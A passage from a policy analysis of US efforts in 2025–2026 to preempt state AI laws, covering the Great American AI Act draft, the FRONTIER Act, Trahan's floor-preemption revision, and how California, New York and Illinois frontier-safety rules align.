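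The order may have discouraged some states. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 by July 2025, though ten of the states that had not were still in session. The number of laws fell less, from 121 to 109. Brennen notes more activity on child safety and data centres, two subjects the order had promised to leave alone. He finds that neither a state's party nor its share of the broadband money explains which states held back.

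In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework only made recommendations, so it did not bind the states. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first detailed bipartisan proposal.

### What the June draft would have done

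Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the federal requirements that the draft paired with preemption. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost $1 million a day. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The draft would have raised that office's annual budget from $15 million to $100 million.

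In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the sponsors' account of the effects. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become federal law, which state attorneys general could still have enforced. California could not have enforced AB 2013, which makes developers of every size publish a summary of their training data. State laws on deploying and using AI would have stayed in force, along with product liability, civil rights, employment, copyright and privacy law.

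In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but argues that it would do more harm than good as written. The problem is the phrase "specifically regulating". Courts tend to look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule on deployment that developers could meet only by retraining their models would probably count as a rule on development.

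Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced Texas's AI law, Colorado's SB 26-189 and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. If that is even partly right, an employer's duty to explain a rejection might well have survived, because it arises after deployment, while the CV company's duty to document its training data might not have. A Denver employer using the company's software would then have had to explain rejections even though the company no longer owed it that documentation.

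The draft would also have addressed an overlap unrelated to the states by extending until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

### The FRONTIER Act and the November elections

The sponsors narrowed the bill over the next seven weeks and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The act bars states only from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. It does not affect general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, or state purchasing. The sponsors present it as a uniform standard in place of a state patchwork in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office. Courts would have to settle whether "new" spares existing laws,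 such as California's.

The bill would also clarify which federal officials can restrict a dangerous model, and how. In June the Commerce Department used export controls, which were designed for other purposes, to make Anthropic withdraw a model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders against a dangerous frontier model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and that no other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds.

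Narrower preemption won over some opponents. A release carried by Capitol Releases announced the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to preempting state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

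| Attempt | State laws affected | Federal duties in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None | Senate rejected it, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | "Onerous" laws, through lawsuits and funding | None | Justice Department joined xAI's suit |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | Left to Congress | No statute |
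| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Sponsors narrowed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New developer duties on catastrophic risk | Similar, depending on the developer's size | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Similar | Proposal |

Democrats won the November elections and are due to control both chambers of Congress in January, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new year. Writing for the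 libertarian Cato Institute, Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill must also survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. In *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), the law firm Epstein Becker Green advises clients that preemption is unlikely in the near term and that they should plan to comply with many states' laws.

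### Alignment without Congress

States can reduce the differences between their laws by copying one another. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 53 has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it to be closer to California's law. Bullock now describes the transparency provisions of the two laws, and of the Illinois bill that followed, as substantially identical.

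The three states' rules still differ in some ways. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) notes that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A developer can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one. The Illinois measure adds a more expensive requirement. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three to require outside audits.

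SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard then complies with California's by meeting it, and violates SB 53 by failing to meet it. The EU has adopted similar mutual recognition for cybersecurity. California's provision would remove a duplicate report without reducing anyone's protection, but the state needs a suitable federal standard to designate.

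A lab can also draft a single safety framework and add whatever each law needs. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish one, and signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must write one too. But a vague framework can be enough. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that covers its practices only in general terms. The laws therefore add little work for a careful lab, which would have written a framework anyway, but they don't make a less careful lab do the same work.

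Under Texas's HB 149, a company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including attempts to make its system misbehave. It can also escape liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, which ordinary liability rules can discourage. Because the NIST framework is national, a company could do the work once and rely on it in any state with a similar rule.

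Few states have a safe harbour for AI companies. Colorado's first AI act rewarded firms for following recognised frameworks, but its replacement does not. Utah gives makers of mental health chatbots a defence if they adopt certain policies. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a broader safe harbour in 2025, which would shield developers who published details of how their models work from some civil suits over AI used by professionals such as doctors. State safe harbours usually protect a company only from liability under the statute that contains them, so a Texas employer that fully followed the NIST framework could still lose a federal disparate impact case.

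### The case for one national rule

Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), a newsletter essay by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, makes the strongest case for broad preemption. Among 17 example bills, Ball finds several versions of "transparency" alone, from notices to employees to a New York proposal that developers list the web address of every source in their training data. Many bills would affect companies in other states. Ball argues that Congress can't displace such rules one at a time, so preemption has to be broad. But the essay dates from January and mostly describes bills, and many bills fail. By July, Brennen reported the "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, one of the categories Ball most disliked.

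Bullock gives a different reason for a federal law. Under the Illinois bill, AI companies pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write rules on who may audit or how, so auditors will compete to give companies the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licences of bad ones. This is a good argument for federal oversight of auditors, but Congress could create that oversight without overriding state law.

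Preemption of Colorado's law would save money only for companies that obey it, since they would no longer bear any of the cost of compliance. Supporters of preemption seldom mention this advantage for careful firms.

### The case against a freeze

Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's minimum into a federal maximum. A freeze also affects future laws. Bullock expects AI's risks to grow and states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Congress passes technology laws so rarely that a temporary framework could become permanent because Congress never replaces it. AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, prefers the FRONTIER Act to the June draft but, in another release on Capitol Releases, asks that state laws stay in place until their federal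 replacements are ready.

Freezing state AI laws without a federal replacement would quickly remove protections. Under the moratorium proposed in 2025, the Denver applicant whose maternity leave lowered her score could still have sued for discrimination, but Colorado could not have required the employer to tell her that software had scored her.

It would also have left most of the CV company's legal problems in place. The conflict over correcting a biased screener arises within federal discrimination law, and the company would still have faced negligence claims, subpoenas for test results and disability law. It would have saved the cost of Colorado's documentation and perhaps of New York City's audit, which matters to a firm with a dozen employees.

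Large labs have more to gain from a national rule, and how much depends on whether it is a ceiling, which displaces state rules, or a floor, which lets states require more. A lab that had to follow a federal law as well as the frontier rules of California, New York and Illinois would have four sets of rules, and so six pairs to reconcile. A ceiling would leave only the federal law. A floor could leave all four in place, although a state might choose to accept compliance with the federal law in place of its own, as California's SB 53 does for incident reports.

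Trahan's revision would therefore protect the public better than the June draft but reduce overlap less. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal rule. A state might require reports within 24 hours but count fewer events as incidents. Until a court had compared that law with the federal rule, a careful lab would probably follow both.
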